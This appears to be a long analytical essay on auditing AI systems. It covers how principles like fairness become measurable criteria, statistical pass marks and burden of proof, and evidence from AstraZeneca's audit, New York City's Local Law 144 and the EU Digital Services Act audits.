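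New sets of AI principles appear often. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), dated 4 December, announces a set that grew out of a meeting King Charles III held with AI leaders in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the companies that agreed to the ten principles, which promote a "human-centred" approach to AI. That term gives an auditor very little basis for assessing a particular chatbot.

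### Why a principle is hard to audit

Codes of AI ethics mostly agree on five principles: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, acting justly and making systems explicable (Mökander and Floridi, 2022, *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*). In 2019 Brent Mittelstadt argued that this agreement hides political disagreement about what words like "fairness" mean. He compared AI with medicine, which relies on similar principles. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and their profession has spent a long time working out what the principles require in particular cases. A doctor who ignores them can lose the right to practise. AI developers have no comparable shared aim, professional history or licence, so the principles give them much less guidance.

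Different definitions of "fair" can require different lending decisions. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay a loan. A lender that could predict this perfectly and lent only to those people would approve 50% of the first group and 30% of the second. To approve 40% of each, it would have to reject ten people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to ten in the second who would not. Both policies have defenders who call them fair. Mökander and Floridi cite a list of more than 20 fairness metrics and note that some definitions of fairness are incompatible. If the criterion is only that the system is fair, the company can choose whichever metric the system passes.

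"Transparency" has the same problem. A bank could publish its model's source code, or it could tell each rejected applicant which fact counted most against them. Each policy would be transparent to somebody, but most applicants would learn nothing from the code.

### Starting from what companies already do

An auditor who asks for a test that companies already run knows that the test is possible, roughly what it costs and what the records look like. If several competitors run it, another company can't easily claim the test is impractical.

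The safety policies of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, already overlap. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that every policy in its first survey, in August 2024, used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. The companies also committed to test whether a model was approaching a threshold and to apply safeguards if it was. An auditor could turn these shared elements into draft criteria fairly quickly.

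In *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (2024), the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, conceded that the science of measuring AI safety was immature, though it thought practitioners had started to agree on some methods. Governments have since begun to write methods down too. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first best-practice guidance from an international network of government institutes. The institute, which tests advanced models, is the network's British member.

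Social media and other recommendation platforms have a longer public record of turning values into tests. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) studied cases at companies including Facebook, Twitter and Spotify, and found that most followed a three-phase pattern, of which clickbait is the simplest example.

1. Identification. Designers notice a bad result and give it a name. Early recommender systems favoured whatever people were most likely to click on, which rewarded tempting headlines whether or not the article was any good.
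2. Operationalisation. The company builds a procedure for finding instances. Yahoo and Facebook used "dwell time", meaning how long a reader stays on a page before coming back. Such simple measures missed too much, so Facebook and the news app Flipboard trained classifiers on examples of clickbait that people had labelled.
3. Adjustment. The company changes the system to make clickbait rarer. It can add the measure to the model's training objective, prefer new versions that lower the measure, or demote individual items as the system serves them.

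Each phase can leave evidence for an auditor to examine, such as a written definition, a set of labelled examples with a record of how often the labellers agreed, or a list of launches, including any that the company approved even though they made the measure worse. A company that has only published a principle has none of this evidence.

Companies have used the same pattern for positive goals. Spotify wanted to be fair to lesser-known musicians, and counted a playlist as "fair" if it contained songs by artists at different levels of popularity. This narrow definition lets anyone with the popularity figures test a playlist for fairness in seconds. But a playlist could pass with an unknown artist's song in last place, where few listeners will reach it, and the definition doesn't cover what musicians earn.

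Stray and colleagues criticise the pattern they found, in which companies deal with problems one at a time, often after the problems have become widespread. Each new measure takes months or years of research and labelling. Fixing one problem can also cause another that is harder to measure, as when a company switches from clicks to time spent in the app and gets less clickbait but more compulsive use. Designers fix the problems they can see, which favours those that affect them and their friends.

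### From a principle to a test, step by step

The drug company AstraZeneca adopted a set of AI principles in November 2020, including one that its AI systems should be fair. A compliance document then expanded each principle into more concrete commitments. For fairness, the company promised to use robust and inclusive datasets where it could, and to treat people equitably in the "design, process, and outcome distribution" of its systems. An auditor still couldn't determine whether AstraZeneca had kept these commitments.

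The auditor needs a particular deployment to go further. AstraZeneca uses language software to prioritise reports of adverse events, such as suspected side effects of a drug, so that staff can respond to the severe ones sooner. The remaining steps might go as follows, though their details are invented.

1. Say who might be treated unfairly. If the software learned mostly from reports that doctors wrote in English, it may underrate reports that arrive in translation or come from patients' relatives.
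2. Say what fairness means for them. An equal share of "urgent" labels would be the wrong aim, because one group may really have more severe reactions. A better aim is that equally serious reports reach a human reviewer equally fast.
3. Build a measure. Every quarter, two clinicians who can't see the software's ranking read a random sample of reports and mark the serious ones. The auditor then calculates how many of those a member of staff had read within 24 hours of arrival, separately for each group.
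4. Write the criterion: "Of the reports that both clinicians marked as serious, staff read at least A% within 24 hours in every group, and the groups differed by no more than B percentage points."

Someone still has to choose A and B. The criterion needs both, because with B alone the company could close the gap between English and translated reports by reading the English ones more slowly. If staff had read 92% of serious English reports within a day and 81% of serious translated ones, the gap would be 11 percentage points, and a manager would know to look first at how translated reports are handled.

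People who care about fairness could object to any of these steps. The first leaves out patients who never report a side effect because they have no doctor to tell. The second rejects equal shares, which is a respectable idea of fairness in other settings. These objections are useful, and nobody could have raised them against the sentence "AI should be fair". Writing the steps also required both sources of criteria. The principle gave the auditor a reason to compare groups, while the time stamps and trained reviewers came from ordinary drug safety practice.

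### Process criteria and outcome criteria

A criterion can concern process or outcomes whether it came from industry practice or general principles. Process criteria cover things a company controls, and an auditor can check them before anyone gets hurt. Mökander and Floridi add that process audits require less access to proprietary data than code audits do. Process criteria may be the only workable kind for rare harms. A small company whose chatbot has 2,000 users will probably see no suicides in a year whether or not its safeguards work, so a count of suicides would provide almost no evidence about the safeguards.

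Outcome criteria are harder to satisfy with paperwork, and they let a company choose its own methods. But a company can miss a target through no fault of its own, or meet one by luck.

A regime can combine the two. A criterion could require the deployer to measure a named outcome, by a stated method and against a stated baseline, and to give the auditor the results. This is a process criterion, because the deployer meets it by measuring, whatever the result, but it would still produce the information about people that most audits lack. It seems a sensible first step where nobody yet knows what result to demand.

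### What existing instruments ask for

The best-known American instrument is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It is voluntary and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", organisations are meant to evaluate properties such as safety, privacy and fairness, and to document whether performance is improving or declining, using field data and consultation with affected communities. This comes close to requiring outcome metrics, but the framework doesn't specify any, and each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate. An employer could follow it conscientiously and measure how satisfied recruiters are with a hiring tool, yet learn little about the tool's effects on applicants.

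ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, covers an organisation's "AI management system", the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which it runs its AI. To be certified by an outside body, an organisation must assess how its systems could affect individuals and society, and must monitor performance, but it chooses what to monitor. The required assessment is a forecast, which could be wrong without anyone finding out. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) classes both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 among the tools that organisations mainly use to govern themselves.

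Some companies that sell AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little supervision) pair an older examination, SOC 2, with AIUC-1, a standard for agents. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant checks a supplier's controls against criteria for security and, if the supplier chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The more demanding version tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. SOC 2 wasn't written for AI and doesn't cover whether a chatbot's answers are true. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. The standard calls for outside specialists to test an agent at least every three months for problems such as invented facts and harmful replies.

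Suppose an accountant and a team of testers both examine an airline's refund chatbot. The accountant would check whether former employees could still read customers' messages. The testers would ask the chatbot awkward questions about refunds and count the false answers. Neither would find out how many customers who were owed a refund received one, even though the airline could answer that from its own records.

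The British programme is at an earlier stage. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, sets out the technical practices and controls that the institute considers most urgent for developers of frontier systems. The institute wants to work with the industry to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, and says it doesn't seek to impose requirements. It focuses on how developers manage risk, including risks that arise during development, before the public has used the model. Criteria based on this programme will therefore probably consist of process measures and tests of models.

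| Instrument | Process measures | Tests of the system's outputs | Outcome metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Recommended | Recommended; the organisation picks them | Encourages field data; names no metric |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Needed for a certificate | The organisation decides | Requires a forecast of effects on people, with no set metric |
| SOC 2 | Needed for a clean report | None specific to AI | None |
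| AIUC-1 | Needed for a certificate | Outside testers, at least quarterly | None |
| UK best-practice programme | In development; none required | None required | None required |

None of these instruments requires a company to measure any particular effect its system has on users, though a buyer can reasonably conclude that a vendor with several of these certificates is well organised.

### Evidence from the field

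Mökander and Floridi spent twelve months watching AstraZeneca prepare for and undergo an audit against its own principles. An outside firm carried out the audit in late 2021, which took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours. The auditors interviewed staff and read documents, first about the company's overall governance and then about particular projects, but they ran no technical tests on any AI model.

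The company first had difficulty deciding what the principles applied to. One manager objected that the team did no AI, only large-scale analytics with standard statistics. The company stopped trying to define AI and listed examples instead. The principles covered an automated test that helps assign patients to the arms of a clinical trial, but not a statistical test that a researcher runs during data analysis. This worked well enough for managers but didn't produce an inventory of the company's systems, so the auditors relied on the business to choose which projects they would examine closely. That weakens the audit considerably, because the business is unlikely to volunteer its worst projects.

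The staff also disagreed about what counts as a risk, with people in research thinking about patients and people in sales thinking about money and contracts. Neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see what data suppliers had used to train the systems the company bought from them.

The audit prompted managers to explain the principles to their teams, and business areas set up procedures so that they would have something to show. Some employees worried that preparing for the audit had become the goal. One participant couldn't see what checking the completeness of documents had to do with AI. Mökander and Floridi defend process audits as a way to check how a company manages quality, but conclude that such audits are "fundamentally unable" to verify the effects that self-learning systems may have over time. Their own study also didn't measure whether the audit changed how any AI system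 behaved. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which makes the study's critical findings somewhat more persuasive than its favourable ones.

A pilot in Singapore included the technical testing that AstraZeneca's audit lacked. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that Singapore's government set up, paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testers. They found that the risks worth testing depended on the application, so the pairs had to spend time deciding what to test. Nobody had suitable test data to hand, so it had to be created. Checking the intermediate steps inside an application could reveal faults that were not visible in its final answers. AI judges were necessary for testing at scale, but people had to check their judgements.

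The pilot supports the main claim for starting from practice, because outsiders tested real applications within a few months. It is weaker evidence about who should choose the criteria, because the deployers had volunteered and helped decide which risks mattered, and the tests covered the applications' outputs but not their effects on people.

Kim and colleagues tried to assess process and outcomes in one method, which they call "assurance" because they think "audit" sounds punitive. The assessor interviews everyone from executives to users and collects documents, data and code. The assessor then fills in a grid with two rows for each topic, one for process and one for outcome, grading each on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The team tried the method on a tool that tagged documents for a large private firm and on one that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They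 interviewed four people about the first tool and seven about the second, then asked six experts for their opinions.

The interviews revealed problems that a test of the software would have missed. The private firm had built its tool partly because executives wanted to show that they were doing something with AI. Nobody had properly consulted the employees who were supposed to use it, and one of the designers admitted to "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user of the tool wanted to know how it was affecting people but had no way to find out.

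That user wouldn't necessarily have learned this from the framework either. By "outcome", Kim and colleagues mean whatever a stage of development produces, such as a dataset, a model or a set of test results. In one example, the lowest grade goes to a system that is worse than the status quo, and the status quo is a proper baseline. But the top grade goes to a system that follows existing best practice and fits the business model. A housing tool could fit an agency's routines and still send homes to the wrong families. The pilots collected no information on outcomes even in this broader sense, and the team interviewed nobody who needed housing. Kim and colleagues also rely on the "widely accepted premise" that good processes lead to better systems, but Donabedian said someone has to establish that link first.

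They acknowledge most of these limits and call their evidence exploratory. Their project received money from a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance. One expert, a lawyer at a car company, said they couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment, so voluntary use may be rare.

### Convenience, conflicts of interest and capture

Companies measure what is easy to measure and useful to them, so criteria taken from practice will tend to have the same gaps. A standard based on common practice also can't fail an entire industry. Kim and colleagues grade systems partly by "baseline industry expectations", and a feed that ranks posts by engagement will meet that baseline if every other feed does the same. The biased health-care algorithm, for example, predicted cost well, which was its industry's usual test.

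Outsiders also see only the industry practices that companies let them see. In earlier versions of the paper by Stray and colleagues, the employer of two of the five authors withheld their names.

Companies that choose their own metrics have a conflict of interest, and even slight dishonesty can make it matter. If a system has an even chance of passing each of five unrelated fairness metrics, it will pass at least one about 97% of the time, and a company that has seen all five results can report only a pass. Vague laws leave room for this. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, points out that the EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of broad "systemic risks" but gives the auditor great discretion to limit their scope. The accounting firm Deloitte had already proposed using its own methods where the law specified none.

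In 2023 the institute argued more broadly that audits entrench the power of the companies they examine. Large companies build the auditing tools and help to write the frameworks. They can absorb the cost of following procedural rules, while lawmakers put off stronger measures such as bans. The AstraZeneca audit gives some support to the point about cost. Two thousand hours is about a year's work for one person, which is little for a company with 76,000 employees but a serious burden for a start-up with ten.

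The institute cites a 2022 congressional hearing as evidence of the industry's preferences. At the hearing, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce called prescriptive regulation premature and supported voluntary frameworks like NIST's. This shows that companies prefer a voluntary framework to a binding law, but not that the framework achieves nothing or that lawmakers would have passed something stronger without it. The institute's contrast with regulators' inspections is more persuasive. When Australia's competition regulator examined the travel site Trivago's algorithm, it was checking whether the company had broken a clear legal standard that the company had no say in setting.

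### Goals from outside, methods from practice

The natural reply is to have affected people and lawmakers decide which outcomes matter, and to draw on companies' experience for ways to measure them. In Britain, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) similarly argues that a government accountable to Parliament must ultimately decide which risks society should accept, with advice from researchers.

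This division deals with part of the problem of convenience. If a legislature asks platforms to report their effect on teenagers' sleep and no platform has measured it, the gap is at least visible. But a goal's meaning can change when someone turns it into a measure. Facebook's stated aim was people's well-being, and its engineers ended up predicting which posts would start conversations. Outsiders therefore need a say in the definition as well as the goal. In the example of the side-effect reports, patients and regulators should have a large part in the first two steps, deciding who is at risk and what fairness means for them. The company and the auditor can do most of the third step.

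The division also reduces the conflict of interest, as long as someone other than the company sets the metric before the results come in. Companies should still propose metrics, because they know their systems best.

Leaving the methods to others works only if lawmakers set the goals, and often they haven't. The British committee lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, the first being that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) add in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. Such a body has a reason to recommend practices that companies already accept, however independent its staff are. Under those conditions, the people who supply the methods also end up choosing the goals.

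Most of the AI Now Institute's objection still stands. Better goals don't make audits cheaper for small companies, though a law could vary its demands with the size of the company and the risk. They also don't guarantee that lawmakers will keep considering stronger measures. Audits can sometimes help with that, and the institute credits outside investigations such as Gender Shades and ProPublica's work with galvanising public campaigns. The investigators in those cases chose the question without the companies' involvement.

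The institute also quotes two critics of the field, Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who ask whether a system would be just even if it performed its task perfectly. Performance criteria can't settle this. An auditor can measure how often a police face-recognition system makes mistakes, but the city council has to decide whether to have it. Even if the system were equally accurate for every skin tone, the council might still not want the city's streets watched in that way.

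## Setting pass marks that an auditor can test

An auditor can test a criterion once someone has chosen a measure and a pass mark, the value at which the criterion counts as met. American hiring already has a rough pass mark in the four-fifths rule, a guideline from federal agencies that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If a tool puts forward 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the selection rates are 40% and 50%. The impact ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.80, so the tool just passes.

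Another 200 applicants would probably have produced a different ratio. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the data are consistent with either a heavy bias against women or a slight one against men. With 10,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to about 0.78 to 0.82, but it still includes the pass mark. An auditor needs a rule for cases where the interval includes the pass mark, and any rule will favor one side.

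### Who has to prove what

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and abandons it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If the auditor presumes that the hiring tool complies, the auditor has to prove that its true ratio is below 0.80. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, the company has to prove that the ratio is at least 0.80. The paper compares the choice of presumption to the burden of proof in law.

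An auditor can fail a tool that complies (a false alarm) or pass one that doesn't (a miss). A false alarm mostly harms the company, though applicants also lose if the employer replaces a fair tool with a biased recruiter. A miss harms the applicants whom the tool wrongly rejects, and they will rarely find out. The auditor starts by presuming either that the tool complies or that it doesn't, and the test caps the chance of wrongly abandoning that presumption, usually at 5%. The cap applies to false alarms if the auditor presumes compliance, and to misses if the auditor presumes non-compliance. The chance of the other error depends largely on how much data the auditor has.

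The table gives the chance of a correct verdict for two tools, with a pass mark of 0.80 and a 5% cap. The biased tool selects 35% of women and 50% of men, and the fair one selects 50% of each.

| Tool | Who has to prove their case | 100 applicants per group | 1,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased (true ratio 0.70) | The auditor | 20% | 80% |
| Fair (true ratio 1.00) | The company | 47% | Over 99% |

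With 100 applicants per group, an auditor who has to prove a violation will miss the biased tool four times out of five, while a company that has to prove compliance will fail about half the time even if its tool is perfectly fair. The burden of proof also affects how much data the auditor gets. Cen and Alur point out that a company has no reason to hand over evidence if the auditor will presume compliance without it, but every reason to do so if the company has to prove compliance.

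It seems sensible to put the burden of proof on the company when it holds the data and a missed harm would be grave, as with a chatbot that teenagers confide in. The same burden would effectively ban a charity with forty applicants from using any tool, because a sample of forty is too small to prove much.

Requiring "statistically significant" results doesn't settle whether a tool passes, because the verdict depends on which question the auditor tests. The tool in an earlier example put forward 84 of 400 women and 180 of 600 men, and the interval around its ratio of 0.70 runs from about 0.56 to 0.88. An auditor who presumes compliance with the 0.80 mark would have to pass this tool, and one who presumes non-compliance would fail it. An auditor who asked only whether men and women had equal chances would report a highly significant difference. New York City's rules on hiring tools require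 enough data for a statistically significant audit but don't specify which of these questions to test. If the auditor presumes compliance and the tool does comply, more data won't help, because a test can reject a presumption but never confirm it. Lam and colleagues, who carry out these audits, created their own criterion, which tests the difference between selection rates under the federal guidelines.

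The auditor also has to choose the measure in advance. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, cite the dispute over the courtroom tool COMPAS as a warning. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than White ones. The developer, Northpointe, instead compared how many of the defendants labelled high-risk in each group did not reoffend, and considered the tool fair by that measure. Each side's calculation supported its verdict on the same data, and a larger sample would not have resolved the dispute.

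Every test depends on assumptions about where the data came from. If an employer supplies records only from its graduate recruitment season, the auditor has to assume the tool treats experienced applicants the same way. Cen and Alur want auditors to state these assumptions openly, because they determine what further information the auditor needs.

### Absolute limits, baselines and improvement

An absolute limit is a fixed number that applies to everyone, such as 0.80. It is easy to explain and lets people compare companies, but it can hide large disparities. A tool that puts forward 99% of men and 90% of women has an impact ratio of 0.91 and passes, even though it rejects women ten times as often as men. Somebody also has to justify the number. The four-fifths rule has been used in American employment practice for decades and is still only a rule of thumb, and there is no equivalent for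 loneliness or political hostility.

A regulator can set a limit relative to a baseline without knowing what a good absolute number would be. For example, a city could require driverless taxis to have no more injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same streets. The natural baseline for a chatbot update is the version it replaces. No experiment can prove that an update has no effect, so the criterion needs a margin, such as "the update does not raise loneliness by more than 0.05 standard deviations". A company that has to prove this about a harmless update needs about 5,000 people on each version to have an 80% chance of succeeding.

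The baseline itself may be poor. A hiring tool that discriminates slightly less than the recruiters it replaced would pass a relative test, and some applicants would reasonably object. A moving baseline also lets small harms accumulate. If each of ten updates makes users lonelier by 0.04 standard deviations, each is within the margin when compared with its predecessor, but the total increase is 0.40. The auditor can detect this by also comparing each update with one fixed version from several years ago.

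The third option is to require improvement, as in the settlement over Meta's housing advertisements, where the targets tighten over time. This suits a system that performs badly when nobody yet knows how well it could perform. However, it can be unfair to companies that start well. A company that cuts a gap between groups from 20 percentage points to 10 would meet a demand to halve the gap, while one that stays at 3 points would not. A regulator can also mistake chance for progress. If it singles out the companies with the worst results, some will have been unlucky that year, and their results will tend to improve the next year even if they change nothing.

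A criterion can combine all three kinds. A regulator might set an absolute floor for the most serious harms, compare each update with a fixed earlier version, and give companies below the floor a timetable to reach it.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

A verdict applies to the system as the auditor tested it. A vendor may retrain a hiring tool every month, an employer may raise the cut-off score, and applicants change what they write once they learn what gets through. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore want auditors to monitor a system for as long as it is in use. They propose treating each desired property, such as fairness or safety, as a constraint and continually estimating the risk that the system is violating it. When the risk exceeds an agreed level, somebody intervenes. If the developer then updates the system and the risk falls back to an acceptable level, the audit has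 succeeded.

Repeating an ordinary test every month would not achieve this, because the false alarms accumulate. A system exactly at its pass mark has a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm in any one test. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to 46% over twelve independent monthly tests and 93% over a year of weekly ones. A company can then plausibly dismiss a real alarm as bad luck. Cen and Alur add that reusing the same data from one audit to the next undermines the statistics further, and that the problem is worse when nobody knows in advance how many audits there will be.

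The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the tests, so each of twelve monthly tests gets a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. With 1,000 applicants per group each month, this stricter standard lowers the chance of catching the biased tool in the table in any given month from 80% to about 44%. The auditor would still almost certainly catch it within a year, but the tool would have screened more applicants by then.

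Vadlamani and colleagues point to a newer family of methods that remain valid however often the auditor checks the results. One version works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and bets on each new batch of data, at odds that would be fair if the system complied. If it does comply, the chance that the money will reach £20 is at most 5%, however long the betting continues. An auditor who reaches £20 can therefore report a violation without having fixed the number of tests beforehand. However, these methods usually need more data than a single planned test.

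Their paper is a research agenda, and they acknowledge that the approach depends on having something measurable to monitor. Fairness has several formal definitions, but much work on AI safety still relies on people recognising unsafe behaviour. The fairness method they describe in most detail also requires the audit data to be statistically interchangeable with the data used to set the method up. Monitoring matters most when the applicants or the job change, but the two sets of data may then no longer be interchangeable.

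Repeating a test can also help a company that has to prove compliance. A tool just short of the pass mark has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck, and a 46% chance of passing at least one of twelve. An auditor should therefore insist on a record of every test the company ran, not just the one it submitted, with the date and the version of the system.

### Local Law 144: a precise measure

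New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. The city council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023 after two rounds of public comment on the rules. The law covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. They may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates that they use the tool.

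For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio as in the example above. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor calculates these ratios for men and women, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The summary must include the rates, the ratios and the number of applicants whose sex or race was unknown. Auditors can leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

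The law sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.30 has complied. The penalty for publishing nothing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The council expected publication to reduce bias, because applicants could avoid biased employers and employers would want fairer tools. But other laws still prohibit discrimination, and a published ratio below 0.80 could help someone sue.

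Researchers soon tested whether applicants could find the audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

The study doesn't conclude that the other employers broke the law, because outsiders couldn't tell whether they had. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. So if two employers use the same software on the same applicants, the law may require only one of them to get an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

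The ratios that employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 below 0.80. Much of the reason is probably that employers chose which results to publish. *Null Compliance* cites interviews in which people who work in auditing said that many hiring tools, possibly most, break the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding a bad result is rational for a client, because a year of the maximum penalty for one violation comes to $547,500 and a discrimination case can cost far more.

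*Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) reports similar fears. It draws on interviews with auditors and other experts, conducted by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the American institute Data & Society. One interviewee with experience at a vendor said everybody was scared of publishing anything below 0.8. Auditors had trouble getting data. One client didn't know the sex of its applicants and assumed that half were women. Other clients argued that they couldn't be biased because they didn't collect such information. Groves concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. But the interviewees valued having one standard calculation, and some reported that companies had adopted wider precautions because of the law.

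*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of these audits. The team spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit up to November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. Much of the difference between that figure and nine out of 386 comes from counting audits instead of ratios. If 2.3% of ratios are below 0.80, an audit that reports 20 unrelated ratios has a 38% chance of including at least one. Some of those low ratios will be due to chance in small groups, so a pass mark that applied to every ratio separately would fail many fair tools.

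Missing data was a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer or vendor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several it didn't know for most of them. The earlier example had 10,000 women and 10,000 men, with a ratio of 0.80. If another 5,000 applicants didn't state their sex and all were women, the ratio would be 0.53 if the tool rejected them all and 1.20 if it selected them all. This range is far wider than the statistical interval of 0.78 to 0.82, and a larger sample won't narrow it if the same share of applicants leave the question blank. Where the audits gave the number missing, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.80 in the worst case. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely. If the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure would be 28%.

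Some audits contained hardly any information about real hiring. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of actual applicants, and in at least one the scores came from a random number generator. Random scores will be about the same on average for every group, whatever the tool does. Employers may also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool. An applicant reading an employer's audit often couldn't tell whether it included data on any of that employer's own applicants.

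Even with perfect data, the measure for scoring tools can miss a disparity in whom the employer selects. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of those are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.43. Lam and colleagues' criteria address a related problem by requiring the company to justify which outcome it counts as selection.

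New York State's comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but most of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Staff told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The department checked 32 companies with published audits and found little wrong, while the comptroller's team identified 17 potential violations.

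The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including closer reviews of bias audits. It declined to look into why complaints were so rare, to search for violations on its own initiative or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a firm that does these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the comptroller's review as the New York development employers should know about.

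Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law had led some employers to give up the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing it. Whether applicants benefited depends on what replaced the tools, but the law doesn't require anyone to calculate an impact ratio for human recruiters.

### The Digital Services Act: a broad duty

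The EU's Digital Services Act covers many of the outcomes that Local Law 144 leaves out, but it has no metrics or pass marks for them. Every year, the largest online platforms and search engines must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, which include illegal content and damage to fundamental rights, public debate, health, minors and users' well-being. They must also act to reduce those risks and hire an independent auditor to check that they have met their obligations. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

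The European Commission's rules on these audits require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but otherwise leave a great deal to the auditor. To judge whether a video app has done enough about its effects on teenagers' mental health, for example, an auditor must first decide what counts as enough, whereas an auditor in New York divides one rate by another.

Most auditors brought their methods from accounting. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking information other than financial accounts. Under this standard, auditors inspect documents, interview managers, watch staff carry out procedures, or repeat those procedures themselves. These methods work well for a ledger, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow,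 but are less suited to a feed that changes with each user. The audit opinion on X (2025), for example, covers the company's "systems and processes", which could be in order while the feed still does harm.

Auditors also had to choose their own benchmarks, even for fairly narrow duties. Platforms have to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations in "plain and intelligible language", but the Act doesn't define this, so each platform and auditor came up with its own interpretation. Solarova and colleagues cite research that tested TikTok's explanations. For 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything, the app gave the reason "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who checked only whether the wording was clear would have missed that the explanation was false.

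The same thing happened with the duty to let people label paid promotions. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared reports on eight platforms that influencers use, and found that all eight passed, although the auditors had understood the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour. Deloitte, which audited LinkedIn, says that platforms interpreted the Act's terms differently, which led to significant variation. It also found that two of the most successful areas in the first year were having a point of contact and a compliance function, both of which an auditor can confirm quickly.

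The overall verdicts look severe. In the first round, in late 2024, 18 of 19 services received a negative opinion, and Wikipedia was the exception. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that 19 of 23 did in the second round, a year later. Of the other four, Stripchat received a fully positive opinion and Snapchat a positive one with comments. KPMG, which audited TikTok in the first round, lists Facebook and Instagram separately. Temu and XNXX were also due for an audit but had published nothing by December 2025.

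The findings on individual obligations were much more favourable. KPMG (2026) calculates that the share of positive findings rose from 72% to 79% between the two rounds, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Evidently a few failures are enough to make the overall opinion negative. The overall opinion is therefore nearly useless for comparing companies, because a platform with one late report and a platform with a dozen serious faults can receive the same one.

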